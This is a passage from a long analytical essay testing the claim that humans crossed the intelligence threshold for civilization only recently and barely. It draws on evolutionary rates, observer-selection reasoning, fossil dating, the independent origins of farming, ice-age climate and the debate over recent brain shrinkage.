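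The two calculations give such different answers because they describe different processes. The first tracks a new mutation as it spreads from a single carrier to the whole population. The second tracks changes in how common existing variants are. Selection on existing variants can therefore change the average within a few dozen generations, although it will slow down if useful variants run low.

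Gingerich's figures show a similar contrast. Over three million years, brain size changed by only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, which would add up to 0.05 standard deviations in 12,000 years. The rate he inferred from one generation to the next is 0.15, more than a thousand times faster, and it matches the typical rate that biologists have measured in living animals and plants. Populations can evidently change quickly, but over long periods they mostly do not, because gains are later reversed or because selection favours the average.

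There are good reasons why selection for intelligence might not persist. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that cleverer animals often need more energy or take longer to mature, and that short-lived animals have less time to benefit from learning. Tattersall and colleagues add that most genes influence several traits, so selection for one trait may worsen others. A sustained rise of 0.01 standard deviations per generation would also imply changes that no one believes happened. The average person today would have ranked about one in a million in intelligence among the first farmers, and the total rise over 60,000 years would be 24 standard deviations.

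But much weaker selection would still damage the timing argument. At 0.001 standard deviations per generation, a tenth of that rate, the average would rise by about half a standard deviation in 12,000 years and by 2.4 in 60,000. The minimum claim allows a margin of only about one standard deviation, so a rise of 2.4 after our ancestors crossed the threshold would make it false. If selection was absent, or changed direction every few centuries, the rise could have been close to zero. General facts about the speed of evolution are consistent with both histories. Defenders of the premise therefore need evidence of what selection did, such as the changes in gene frequencies that geneticists can now follow in ancient DNA.

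### Is one civilization enough evidence?

The critic who objected in 2011 to generalizing from a sample of one also said he would accept a strong theory of how civilizations arise instead of a larger sample. The defenders' best reply is that the timing argument rests on the relative speeds of two processes, not on generalizing from a sample.

The timing argument treats intelligence like the water level in a reservoir and the threshold for civilization like the top of the dam. Someone who knows that the reservoir rises by a few centimetres a year, and sees it begin to spill over, can tell that the water is barely higher than the dam without seeing any other dams. Even if the water began spilling an hour before she arrived, its level would be almost the same, because it rises so little in an hour.

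This answers part of the objection. The evidence for a slow rise comes from more than one case, since Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. The evidence that civilization follows soon after the threshold is weaker. In the comparison with the dam, we know when the water began to spill, but we can't see the top of the dam. An engineer might have opened a gate halfway down, letting water out when its surface was already far above the opening. Similarly, a change in climate at the end of the ice age could have made farming possible when humans were already well above the intelligence it required. To rule this out, we would need either the theory that the critic asked for, which does not exist, or other species that crossed the threshold. The extinct hominins are some help, but they were our close relatives. Farming also began independently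 in several parts of the world, but always among *Homo sapiens*, so we can learn from those cases what conditions farming needs, but not how much intelligence it needs.

We shouldn't expect to find other examples on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have taken over the niche of the dominant toolmaker and driven many other species to extinction. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from reaching it, most civilizations will find no neighbours of comparable intelligence, however easily such intelligence evolves. The absence of a second civilization on Earth is therefore only weak evidence that the threshold is hard to reach.

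Even if the reply succeeds, it supports only a claim about humans, not a law about civilizations. A species on another planet might evolve intelligence faster than we did, or take longer to start a civilization once it was capable of one. It would then be further above the minimum intelligence when its civilization began.

### Do observers get a biased view?

People can ask how civilization began only on planets where it did begin. Shulman and Bostrom examine how this affects inferences from evolution. They ask whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers could produce machine intelligence, but the statistical problem is the same. They imagine one universe in which evolution leads smoothly to human-level intelligence on most planets with life, and another in which it needs such luck that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds. In both, every civilization that looks into its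 past finds that its ancestors evolved intelligence. On at least one common view of how to reason about such cases, we therefore can't infer from our existence alone which universe we live in.

This bias keeps us from knowing how hard it was to reach the threshold, but the timing argument is about how far above it we are. Even if only one planet in a billion produced a species capable of civilization, that species would still be just above the threshold if its intelligence rose gradually and it started building a civilization promptly.

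The bias could matter if our ancestors reached the threshold through extreme luck. If a civilization could arise only after a large jump in intelligence, everyone able to discuss the question would have such a jump in their ancestry, however improbable it was. The improbability of large jumps would then be no reason to think that our ancestors' intelligence rose gradually. But if a gradual route was also available, it would account for most civilizations, and we could dismiss the jump as unlikely.

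We can test for this kind of hidden luck using the dates of evolutionary events. The physicist Brandon Carter called a step in evolution hard if it was unlikely to happen in the time available. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with time for hundreds of throws but hard with time for only a dozen.

Yudkowsky explains the test with lockpickers. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, one after another, and each lock takes more than five hours on average. One might take ten hours and another a hundred. Nearly everyone fails, and the few who succeed spend no longer on average on the hundred-hour lock than on the ten-hour one, because anyone who spent long on either ran out of time. The times at which they open the locks are scattered at random over the five hours. The economist Robin Hanson,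 whose version Shulman and Bostrom quote, used five locks and a one-hour limit. Even if one of those locks took a million years on average, the successful lockpickers would typically have opened it in 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

Hard steps in evolution should be spread out over the whole period in which a planet can support life, about 5.5 billion years for Earth. If there were five such steps, the chance that a particular one followed the step before it within six million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short for even one.

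The two conclusions differ because a recent step may have followed a long wait. If the lucky change became possible only with *Australopithecus*, it came improbably fast. But it might have been possible in any mammal for the previous 50 million years and happened to occur in our branch. By the same calculation, the chance of a wait of 50 million years or less is between 4 and 5 per cent, which fits Yudkowsky's verdict that a hard step between mice and humans is improbable but not quite impossible. So the dates make an astronomically lucky jump in our recent past unlikely, but they don't rule out a jump that evolution could be expected to make every few million years. Such a jump would not be hard in Carter's sense, but it could still carry a species well past the threshold.

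Observer bias might also affect the premise that civilization begins soon after a species becomes capable of it. Perhaps hardly any capable species ever start one, and ours is a rare exception. Philosophers disagree about how to treat our existence as evidence, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the people who exist. You would be certain to find yourself in the first ten rooms after heads but would have only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates a hundred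 times as many people, which cancels the first effect and makes the two outcomes equally likely.

Suppose we compare the view that every capable species starts a civilization with the view that one in a thousand does. Under the self-sampling assumption, if we sample only from members of civilizations, the existence of our own civilization favors neither view. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds of the first view rise about a thousandfold before we examine any fossils, because it implies a thousand times as many civilizations. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

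The length of the delay is still informative whichever assumption we adopt. Suppose that capable species survive for a million years. If nearly all of them start a civilization, with the same chance every year and an average wait of 20,000 years, 45 per cent will do so within 12,000 years. If only one in a thousand ever does, at a random time in the million years, just 1.2 per cent of those that succeed will do so within the first 12,000. Observers will find a civilization in their past in either case, but a delay of 12,000 years or less is almost forty times as likely in the first.

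The same reasoning works against the timing argument if the delay was long. If capable species wait an average of 20,000 years before starting a civilization, fewer than one in a million will wait 288,000 years, the time between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farms. So if our species was capable of civilization from the beginning, either the average wait is longer than 20,000 years or something else, such as the climate, held our species back.

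## The delay between modern humans and the first farms and cities

Colin Renfrew, a British archaeologist, called the long delay before farming the sapient paradox. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), he dated the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago and asked why villages, towns and cities are only about 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind was in place so early. The timing argument works only if people became capable of civilization fairly late in that delay.

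### The oldest *Homo sapiens*

Most researchers now trace our species back further than Renfrew did, because of fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Mining exposed the site in 1960, and a nearly complete skull turned up the next year. Researchers first thought the remains were African Neanderthals about 40,000 years old, and a later test on one of the fossils gave 160,000 years. In 2017 Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues reported more bones and an age of 315,000 years, give or take 34,000, in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*. The date comes from thermoluminescence, a method that measures how long ago fire last heated a stone.

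Hublin and colleagues compared the fossil faces in shape with those of Neanderthals, older hominins and living people. One skull was in fragments, so they tried nine reconstructions of its face, and all nine fell within the range of living people. The braincases, which were long and low rather than round like ours, fell outside that range. The team concludes that evolution over the past 300,000 years mainly affected the braincase. A modern face at this date therefore doesn't show that the brain worked like ours.

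At the time, Scientific American reported that other scientists disagreed about what the finds showed. Most have since accepted the team's view. *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco* (2025) describes the fossils as widely recognized as the earliest known members of the *Homo sapiens* lineage. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026), which presents much older Moroccan fossils from about 773,000 years ago, also treats the people of Jebel Irhoud as the earliest of our species. But a lineage can include ancestors who were not yet fully modern. Many researchers have reserved the term "anatomically modern" for later fossils, beginning with Ethiopian ones about 195,000 and 160,000 years old. Hublin and colleagues think any sharp line between the earlier and later fossils reflects gaps in the fossil record.

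### Was there a human revolution?

Archaeologists can tell little from fossils about what people could learn or plan, so they look at what people made. Many used to believe that art, ornaments, complex tools and long-distance trade all appeared within a short time, about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, a change they called the human revolution. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributed it to a late change in the brain. According to Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*, few experts accepted this idea, even among those who agreed that behaviour had changed suddenly. Most of that group preferred social or demographic causes, such as a growing population.

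Klein's view would fit the minimum claim well, because if human brains became modern 50,000 years ago, farming began only about 38,000 years later. But that change in the brain might have raised human intelligence well past the threshold for civilization in a single jump.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the revolution was an illusion caused by too much attention to Europe. They found most of its supposed signs in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, during the Middle Stone Age, which began some 300,000 years ago. Africans of that period made blades and bone tools, fished, traded over long distances and ground pigments. These practices appeared at sites far apart in place and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans built up modern behaviour gradually and later carried it to other continents.

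One defender of the late date, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, would accept an earlier date only for large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed deposits. Finds from southern Africa partly meet that standard. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes several engraved plaques from Blombos Cave, about 80,000 years old, along with pierced shells and mixed pigments. In its account, people kept adding new techniques to old ones from around 100,000 years ago. That is still long after *Homo sapiens* first appeared. *The mystery of language evolution* calls the traces those first humans left in Africa "remarkably archaic".

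More recent work has also cast doubt on a steady build-up. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods of little change. They attribute this variation to people with similar mental capacities living in different circumstances, with population size and contact between populations playing a key part. They see no direct connection with any simple change in the brain.

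If they are right, the absence of beads or engravings at a site is poor evidence that its inhabitants could not make them. Studies of recent peoples support this. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* examines nearly complete records of the possessions of three African forager groups, especially symbolic objects, and concludes that many fully modern populations would leave archaeologists scant evidence of their modernity. People may therefore have been able to engrave plaques long before they made the first one we know of. But engraving ochre is much easier than founding a town, so even an undisputed engraving from 200,000 years ago would not show that its maker was capable of civilization.

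### Dating abilities by shared ancestry

We can use living populations to date an ability without relying on what survives in the ground. If every population has the ability, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors had it too, so it had probably evolved by the time the populations first separated.

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*. The earliest known division among living people separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from the ancestors of everyone else. If the capacity for language had evolved after that, we would expect some populations today to have no language or to communicate in a fundamentally different way, but none do. The team collected 15 genetic studies that estimated when the division happened. The median estimate from the whole-genome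 studies was about 135,000 years ago.

That date is uncertain. Taken together, the ranges given by the 15 studies extend from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. Miyagawa and colleagues dismiss an older estimate of 300,000 years as implausible, but later the same year Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, dated the division to between 240,000 and 310,000 years ago. They studied DNA from 28 people who lived in southern Africa between about 10,200 and 150 years ago, and based this date on the seven best ancient genomes available from the region. Ancient DNA helps because living southern Africans have mixed with other peoples, which makes them look more closely related to the rest of humanity than their ancestors were. But the result also depends on the mutation rate and the length of a generation, and researchers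 do not know either exactly.

An ability can become universal through mixing between populations as well as through shared ancestry. When people from two populations have children together, a useful gene can pass from one population to the other, so a mutation that arose 80,000 years ago might have reached everyone later. Findings by Jakobsson and colleagues make this less plausible, at least for southern Africa. They detected no arrivals from eastern or western Africa until about 1,400 years ago. They think any mixing between then and the time the populations divided, some 150,000 to 200,000 years ago, is unlikely to have been large enough to detect. A very beneficial gene could still have arrived with a few migrants who left no other detectable trace.

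The capacity for language might be older still. *On the antiquity of language* (2013) argues that its biological basis developed slowly and that scholars have underestimated the abilities of Neanderthals. If language were all that civilization required, this would make the wait before farming longer. But people may have been able to talk for a very long time before they could have started a civilization, so we need evidence of the ability to start one.

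### Farming began many times

The best evidence of that ability is that foragers in several parts of the world took up farming independently. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, list seven fairly well understood centres: the Near East, north China, south China, sub-Saharan Africa, the south-central Andes, central Mexico and the eastern United States. They add highland New Guinea and Amazonia as disputed cases and put the total at about ten. The main evidence that the seven were independent is that farmers in each began with different local plants. Archaeologists find no crops from other centres in the early layers, and no sign that the first farmers had neighbours who already farmed.

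Later work has not changed the number much. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* (2021) lists Near Oceania, the region that includes New Guinea, alongside the better-known centres. According to *Unravelling domestication* (2025), people in the Ethiopian highlands seem to have domesticated several crops of their own, including finger millet and coffee. The total depends on whether we count neighbouring regions separately.

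Farming did not begin everywhere at the same time. In the Near East, people began to domesticate wheat and barley around 11,600 years ago or soon after. People in Mexico grew squash by about 10,000 years ago. Richerson and colleagues dated Mexican maize to only 6,200 years ago, but microscopic plant remains have since shown that it dates to about 9,000 years ago. Farmers in north China had advanced methods by 8,500 years ago, and people in eastern North America were growing sunflowers, squash and other local plants by about 6,000 years ago.

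Cities also arose more than once. Renfrew writes in *Becoming Human* that the first urban centres appeared in Mesopotamia not long after 4000 BC, and that writing followed soon afterwards there and in Egypt. Those two regions were close enough to influence each other. Mesoamerica, the region of Mexico and Central America where the Maya later lived, was too far away for that, and its peoples went from foraging to cities and writing without help from the Old World.

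The peoples who invented farming had separated from one another long before. Renfrew dates the spread of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa to around 60,000 years ago, and people had reached New Guinea by about 50,000 years ago. The ancestors of Native Americans separated from other Asians later, but still many thousands of years before anyone farmed. If the peoples of the Near East and New Guinea both inherited the ability to start farming from their common ancestors, those ancestors had it at least 50,000 years ago.

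Evidence from West Africa might push the date back further. People there domesticated millet independently, and Jakobsson and colleagues estimate that western Africans separated between 150,000 and 200,000 years ago from eastern Africans, who are more closely related to people outside Africa. But western Africans have had more contact with other populations since separating than New Guineans had, so 50,000 years is the safer limit.

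The alternative is that the ability evolved separately in each region. This is conceivable, since selection could have acted on the same standing variation in several populations at once, but they would have had to improve at very similar rates. Suppose that two populations started out equal 50,000 years ago, and the slower one took 40,000 years to reach the threshold. If the other improved 10 per cent faster, it would have got there about 3,600 years earlier, and if it improved 50 per cent faster, more than 13,000 years earlier. The dates for the Near East and eastern North America are less than 6,000 years apart, so their rates would have had to be within about 16 per cent of each other, on different continents and in very different conditions. It would also be a coincidence that several populations crossed the threshold just after an ice age ended. A common inheritance and a change in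 the environment explain both facts more easily.

The following table compares the dates that these kinds of evidence suggest. Each delay runs to the first farms, about 12,000 years ago.

| Evidence | Ability present by | Delay before farming |
|---|---|---|
| Klein's late change in the brain | 50,000 years ago | 38,000 years |
| Separation of peoples who invented farming | 50,000 years ago | at least 38,000 years |
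| Continual innovation in Africa | 100,000 years ago | 88,000 years |
| First division of living peoples (Miyagawa and colleagues) | 135,000 years ago | 123,000 years |
| First division of living peoples (Jakobsson and colleagues) | 300,000 years ago | 288,000 years |

Only the second row is based on the ability to start farming. The dates of the first division show when people were capable of language, and they apply to civilization only if nothing else essential to it evolved later. People from every living population now run farms, cities and industries, which suggests that nothing did, although taking part in a civilization might require less than starting one.

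### Why nobody farmed in the ice age

If people were capable of farming 50,000 years ago, we need to explain why they waited. Richerson and colleagues propose that the climate made farming impossible during the last ice age and that competition made it unavoidable afterwards.

They identify three problems with the ice-age climate. The first was a shortage of carbon dioxide, from which plants build their tissues. Air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice show that the atmosphere contained about 190 parts per million during the last ice age and about 250 at the start of the Holocene, the warmer and steadier epoch of the past 11,700 years. Within that range, plants grow less when they have less carbon dioxide. They also lose more water, because they develop more of the pores through which they take in the gas. This worsened the second problem, which was that much of the world was very dry. In two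 models of plant growth, the land stored 33 and 60 per cent less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age than in the Holocene.

The third problem was that the climate kept changing. Between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, sea temperatures off central California swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Ice from Greenland shows that large changes often began within a few years, and spikes of warmth or cold lasting a decade or two interrupted longer spells. Richerson and colleagues estimate that floods and droughts that now occur once a century might have occurred once a decade, so that farmers would have suffered crippling losses in more years than not. Farmers who specialize in one or two crops have much less choice than foragers, who can switch to another plant when one fails, as the Native peoples of California did when one kind of oak produced few acorns.

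Farming also takes a long time to develop. People who live mainly on plants must learn to cope with toxins and too little protein, and they have to reorganize their year around sowing and harvest. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, the shift from ordinary hunting and gathering to settled farming villages took about 4,000 years. If an ice-age people had begun this shift, the climate would have changed several times before they completed it.

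Once farming was possible, it tended to spread, because it could support more people on the same land than foraging could. It spread from the Near East to Europe's Atlantic coast in about 4,000 years. If farming had succeeded and lasted anywhere on a large landmass during the ice age, it should therefore have spread widely enough for archaeologists to find it, but they have found no sign of such a spread.

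The Natufians, who lived in the eastern Mediterranean, provide a small test of the hypothesis. During a warm spell from about 14,500 to 12,900 years ago, they settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. In the Younger Dryas, the climate became cold and unstable again for 1,300 years, and they went back to moving around. When the cold ended, their successors domesticated the plants that the Natufians had gathered. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout, so it can't explain why the Natufians abandoned their villages. This suggests that the unstable climate was the main obstacle, although Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the three causes.

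Some archaeologists think instead that the hardship of the Younger Dryas pushed the Natufians into their first attempts at cultivation. Richerson and colleagues object that the climate worsened and recovered in a similar way about 15 times during the ice age without leading to farming. But a defender of the minimum claim could reply that if the earlier warm spells produced no villages of seed-gatherers and the last one did, perhaps people had become more capable in the meantime. Another possible explanation is that the carbon dioxide level had begun to rise two or three thousand years before the last warming. People had also had longer to improve their tools for processing plants.

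Neither of two older explanations that leave out the climate fits the dates well. The first is that people began to farm when their numbers outgrew the supply of wild food, but human populations can grow too quickly for this to have taken 30,000 years. Richerson and colleagues use a standard equation, in which growth slows as food runs short, to calculate that a population growing by at most 1 per cent a year would go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of its limit in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people spreading across the whole Old World would need only about 1,400 years. The second explanation is that people first had to become familiar with the plants around them. That would account for a delay of a few thousand years, but not for tens of thousands of years with little progress towards farming.

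A good climate was not enough to produce farming. Most farming centres developed thousands of years into the Holocene. When Europeans arrived, the peoples of California and Australia still lived by foraging, although much of their land was suitable for crops. Richerson and colleagues attribute such differences to factors such as a lack of suitable plants, geographical isolation and the slow change of social customs, not to any difference in ability. If capable people could go without farming for 10,000 years of favourable climate, the same could have happened in earlier periods.

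### The test of the last interglacial

The last interglacial is the hardest case for the hypothesis. This warm interval between ice ages began about 130,000 years ago and lasted some 15,000 to 20,000 years. *Homo sapiens* already existed, the ice had retreated, and carbon dioxide was more plentiful than at the start of the Holocene. Yet archaeologists have found no farms from that time and no tools for processing large amounts of seed.

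Richerson and colleagues describe the humans of the last interglacial as uniformly archaic in their behaviour and think they very likely lacked both the minds and the culture to develop agriculture. On this view, people became capable of farming some time between 130,000 and 50,000 years ago, and then the climate delayed them. The best-known climate explanation of the delay therefore includes a threshold that people crossed fairly late, as the minimum claim requires.

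But their reason for that conclusion is weaker now than it seemed in 2001. They relied on how simple people's possessions were, and work on African prehistory and modern foragers shows that we can infer little from that. Renfrew's paradox also counts against their reasoning. If people who left few signs of modern behaviour must have been incapable of farming, then so must many foragers whose close relatives took it up.

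The climate of the last interglacial may also have been less favourable than its warmth suggests. Antarctic ice shows a short, sharp peak in temperature in each of the four interglacials before the Holocene, whereas the Holocene has been a long plateau. A Greenland core suggests that the last interglacial was more variable than the Holocene, but a second core from nearby does not match it. Other northern records show a stable period from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, almost as long as the Holocene so far. Richerson and colleagues left the question open, saying they needed better records of rapid climate changes from that time.

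Even if the climate of the last interglacial was stable for ten thousand years, the absence of farming then is weaker evidence than it seems. All securely dated *Homo sapiens* fossils older than 90,000 years come from Africa or the adjacent edge of Asia. Of the ten or so places where people invented farming in the Holocene, only two or three are in that area: the Near East, sub-Saharan Africa and perhaps the Ethiopian highlands. Suppose that people in the last interglacial were as likely to invent farming there as people in the Holocene were, and that inventions occurred independently and at random. We would then expect two or three inventions, and the probability of none would be *e*⁻² or *e*⁻³, which is 14 or 5 per cent. If the climate was suitable for only half as long, an expected number of two would fall to one, and the probability of none would rise to 37 per cent.

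If people were incapable of farming, the probability of no farms was 100 per cent. The absence of farms therefore favours incapacity by a factor of 3 to 20. That is worth taking seriously, but it would not convince someone who had good reasons to think people were capable by then. The factor would be smaller if there were fewer people than in the early Holocene, since they would presumably have made fewer discoveries. It would also be smaller if some people had begun to cultivate plants and then given up when the cold returned, because we might never find evidence of this 120,000 years later.

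### What the delay says about the threshold

Even the longest delay in the table is only about 4 per cent of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split, so a defender of the minimum claim can say that civilization followed soon after people became capable of it. On the earlier estimates of brain growth, only that delay could have added more than the one standard deviation the claim allows.

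The table's dates are only dates by which people had already crossed the threshold, but this reasoning treats them as the time of the crossing. The difference matters if the ice age climate made farming impossible, however capable people were. Farming would then have begun after the ice age whether people had become capable 50,000, 300,000 or a million years earlier, so we couldn't use its start date to work out how long they had been capable. The lack of farming in the last interglacial is some evidence that people were not yet capable 130,000 years ago, but that is the only earlier period that was long enough and had fairly modern people, and its climate is still in dispute.

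Richerson and Boyd's *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* describes a history in two stages. People evolved the capacity for cumulative culture over several hundred thousand years, but they used it to build complex societies only in the Holocene. If this account is right, whether humans are the least intelligent species that could have built a civilization depends on how far that capacity had evolved by the end of the first stage. We can't determine that from the date the second stage began.

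The number of independent origins also bears on the question, because a species barely capable of something should not do it ten times in quick succession. The earlier calculation makes this more precise. A fall of one standard deviation in average ability cut the number of potential discoverers by a factor of 43 if only rare outliers could make the discovery, but by a factor of only 3 if anyone of at least average ability could.

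Suppose inventions of farming happen at random, at a rate proportional to the number of such people. If the factor is 43, ten inventions in the Holocene would become 0.23 on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 21 per cent. The less able species would probably have remained foragers, as the minimum claim says. If the factor is 3, the average would be 3.3, and the chance of at least one would be 96 per cent. The minimum claim would then be false, at least for farming.

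The answer changes again if farming resulted from many small improvements that each depended on the one before. The Near East's 4,000 years would become 12,000 if a less able species took 3 times as long to make each improvement, and 172,000 if it took 43 times as long. With the smaller factor, that species would be producing its first farming villages about now, so even a modest drop in ability might have prevented cities. Early cultivation probably depended more on many ordinary gatherers than on a few exceptional people, which makes the smaller factor more plausible. But it also developed slowly, in many steps, so ten independent origins do not prove that people had more ability than they needed.

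## Whether human intelligence was still rising

On the minimum claim, our ancestors' intelligence was still rising when they became capable of building a civilization, and they built one before their intelligence rose much further. But human intelligence might already have levelled off by then. Evolution stops raising a trait when the drawbacks of a further increase match its benefits, and for foragers that point could be well above the intelligence that farms and cities require.

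Suppose that a brain of size *x* adds *b* ln(*x*) to its owner's number of surviving children, so that each increase in size helps less than the one before. Suppose also that feeding the brain reduces that number by *cx*, so that each increase subtracts the same amount. The net benefit is greatest when *x* = *b*/*c*, so selection favours larger brains below that size and smaller ones above it. If cooking cut *c* by a fifth, the best size would rise by a quarter, so brain size can level off and then rise again when a species' way of life changes. But *b* depends on how much intelligence helps people who hunt, gather and raise children in small bands, so the best size does not depend on what it takes to found a city.

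*Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, a question on an online forum, gives a reason to expect levelling off. Humans owe their dominance almost entirely to their collective intelligence, so evolution should have selected strongly for intelligence until the returns diminished. The post also illustrates how hard it is to say where that happens. It counts the steps from 12.5 per cent of predictions correct to 25, 50, 75 and then 87.5 as equal improvements in accuracy. The number of extra correct predictions grows with each step up to 50 per cent and shrinks with each step after it, so the same improvement can bring growing returns at a low level of ability and shrinking returns at a high one.

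The two views make different predictions:

| | Still climbing | Levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in *Homo sapiens* before farming | rising | steady |
| Gene variants that raise ability, before farming | becoming more common | little overall change |
| Ability after farming changed people's lives | probably still rising | up, down or steady, depending on the new costs and benefits |
| What we can infer from the date of the first farms | a small margin above the threshold, if the delay was short | nothing about the margin |

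The last row matters most for the minimum claim. If human intelligence stopped rising 300,000 years ago, people then were already as capable as the first farmers. They must have crossed the threshold even earlier, and we can't work out from the date of the first farms how much further intelligence rose before levelling off.

### Brain size before and after farming

Brain size clearly increased overall during the past two million years. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew within species, slowly in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in the Neanderthals. They take this variation as evidence against a single, constant pressure for larger brains. The acceleration would fit a feedback loop in which larger brains made social life, technology or language more complex, and the added complexity favored still larger brains. Tattersall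 doubts such explanations. He would expect growth driven by social life or another process within species to be smooth, but he sees repeated long periods without growth, sometimes across the whole Old World.

A species in the middle of such a feedback loop would fit the minimum claim well. The question is whether the growth continued in *Homo sapiens* until farming began. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute about what happened long after that.

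DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected the volumes of 985 skulls from the past ten million years, 699 of them from the Holocene. They used change-point analysis, which fits connected straight lines to the data and estimates where the slope changes. Their main analysis, which excluded four skulls from two small-brained species, placed the changes at about 2.1 million, 1.5 million and 3,000 years ago. Converted into percentages, the growth rate per million years was about 7 per cent before the first change, 124 per cent between the first and second, and 55 per cent between the second and third. In the last 3,000 years, brains shrank by about 11 per cent, roughly fifty times as fast as they had ever grown.

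The team rejected most of the explanations it considered because the dates did not match. Human bodies also became smaller, but that began around 50,000 years ago, and by an earlier estimate the loss of 5 kg in body mass would account for only about 22 cm³ of brain. The team suggests instead that people in large societies needed smaller brains because they could rely on knowledge that others held or had written down. They compare this to ant colonies, which make decisions that no single ant could, although they acknowledge that ant and human brains work very differently. In the formula above, this would mean that *b* fell while *c* stayed the same.

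Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, argued that the recent shrinkage was a product of the sample. More than half the skulls came from two sources and dated from the last century. Only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the shrinkage supposedly happened, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Complex societies also arose at different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date for the shrinkage would be strange. Of the recent skulls, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, whose societies had not gone through the transition that supposedly caused the shrinkage.

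Villmoare and Grabowski used one average measurement per century for the *Homo sapiens* skulls, so that the last century would not dominate the result. They found no trend over the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000, and no sudden change around 3,000 years ago. Even in the original data, the change at 3,000 years was not statistically significant in a test that the first team had not reported.

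DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that averaging by century gives one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They also revised their data, removing a problematic nineteenth-century collection and adding skulls from the disputed period. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Pleistocene averaged 1,458 cm³. Their recent sample averaged 1,304 cm³, and a larger worldwide sample of 5,288 skulls averaged 1,349 cm³. The loss is therefore 154 or 109 cm³, depending on which sample represents people today. They list 19 earlier publications that report declines, which average 8.5 per cent.

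The reply gives good evidence that brains are smaller now than in the ice age, but weaker evidence for when they shrank. A comparison of two averages can't show when the change happened, and the original date was based on very few skulls. A gradual decline over 10,000 years, starting at different times in different places, would fit most of the evidence.

Neither side of the dispute found any upward trend in *Homo sapiens* brain volume during the Pleistocene, and this agreement matters more for the minimum claim than the dispute does. If brains had kept growing at the rate that the 2021 analysis found for the previous million years, they would have gained about 13 per cent, or roughly 180 cm³, between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farms. That is more than one standard deviation, so a sample of 136 skulls should show at least a hint of it. However, the sample includes few older skulls,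 with only one from an entire cold stage of the last ice age.

Püschel and colleagues did find growth within *Homo sapiens*. Their result may differ because their model estimates each species' trend partly from the trends in other species, which can make a flat trend look more like the rest. Gingerich's second phase of growth also lasts until about 10,000 years ago, but he grouped skulls into 100,000-year periods, so a levelling off in the last three would be hard to see.

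A long rise in brain size can end, and even reverse slightly, without any change in society such as the building of cities. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* compares fossils with a mathematical model of how the brain grows and evolves. In the model, brain size peaks about 180,000 years ago and then falls by about 20 g. The real decline was larger and later, so the model does not fully explain it.

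A smaller brain does not necessarily mean a less intelligent person. According to Yudkowsky, brain size in living people has a correlation of about 0.3 with *g*, the general factor psychologists derive from different mental tests, and other influences such as childhood nutrition probably account for some of that. Even if the whole correlation were causal and also held across time, a brain one standard deviation smaller would imply a loss of only 0.3 standard deviations in *g*, or four to five IQ points. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* argues that brain size is a poor guide to ability, because technology advanced during the ten thousand years in which brains shrank. But people inherit tools and techniques from earlier generations, so technology could have advanced even if individual ability had declined.

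### The costs of a larger brain

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy, or about 300 kilocalories a day for someone who uses 1,500 at rest. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10 per cent larger would need another 30 kilocalories a day, about the energy in a third of a banana. A forager would have to find that extra energy every day, even during famines. A young child's brain also takes a much larger share of the child's energy than an adult's does.

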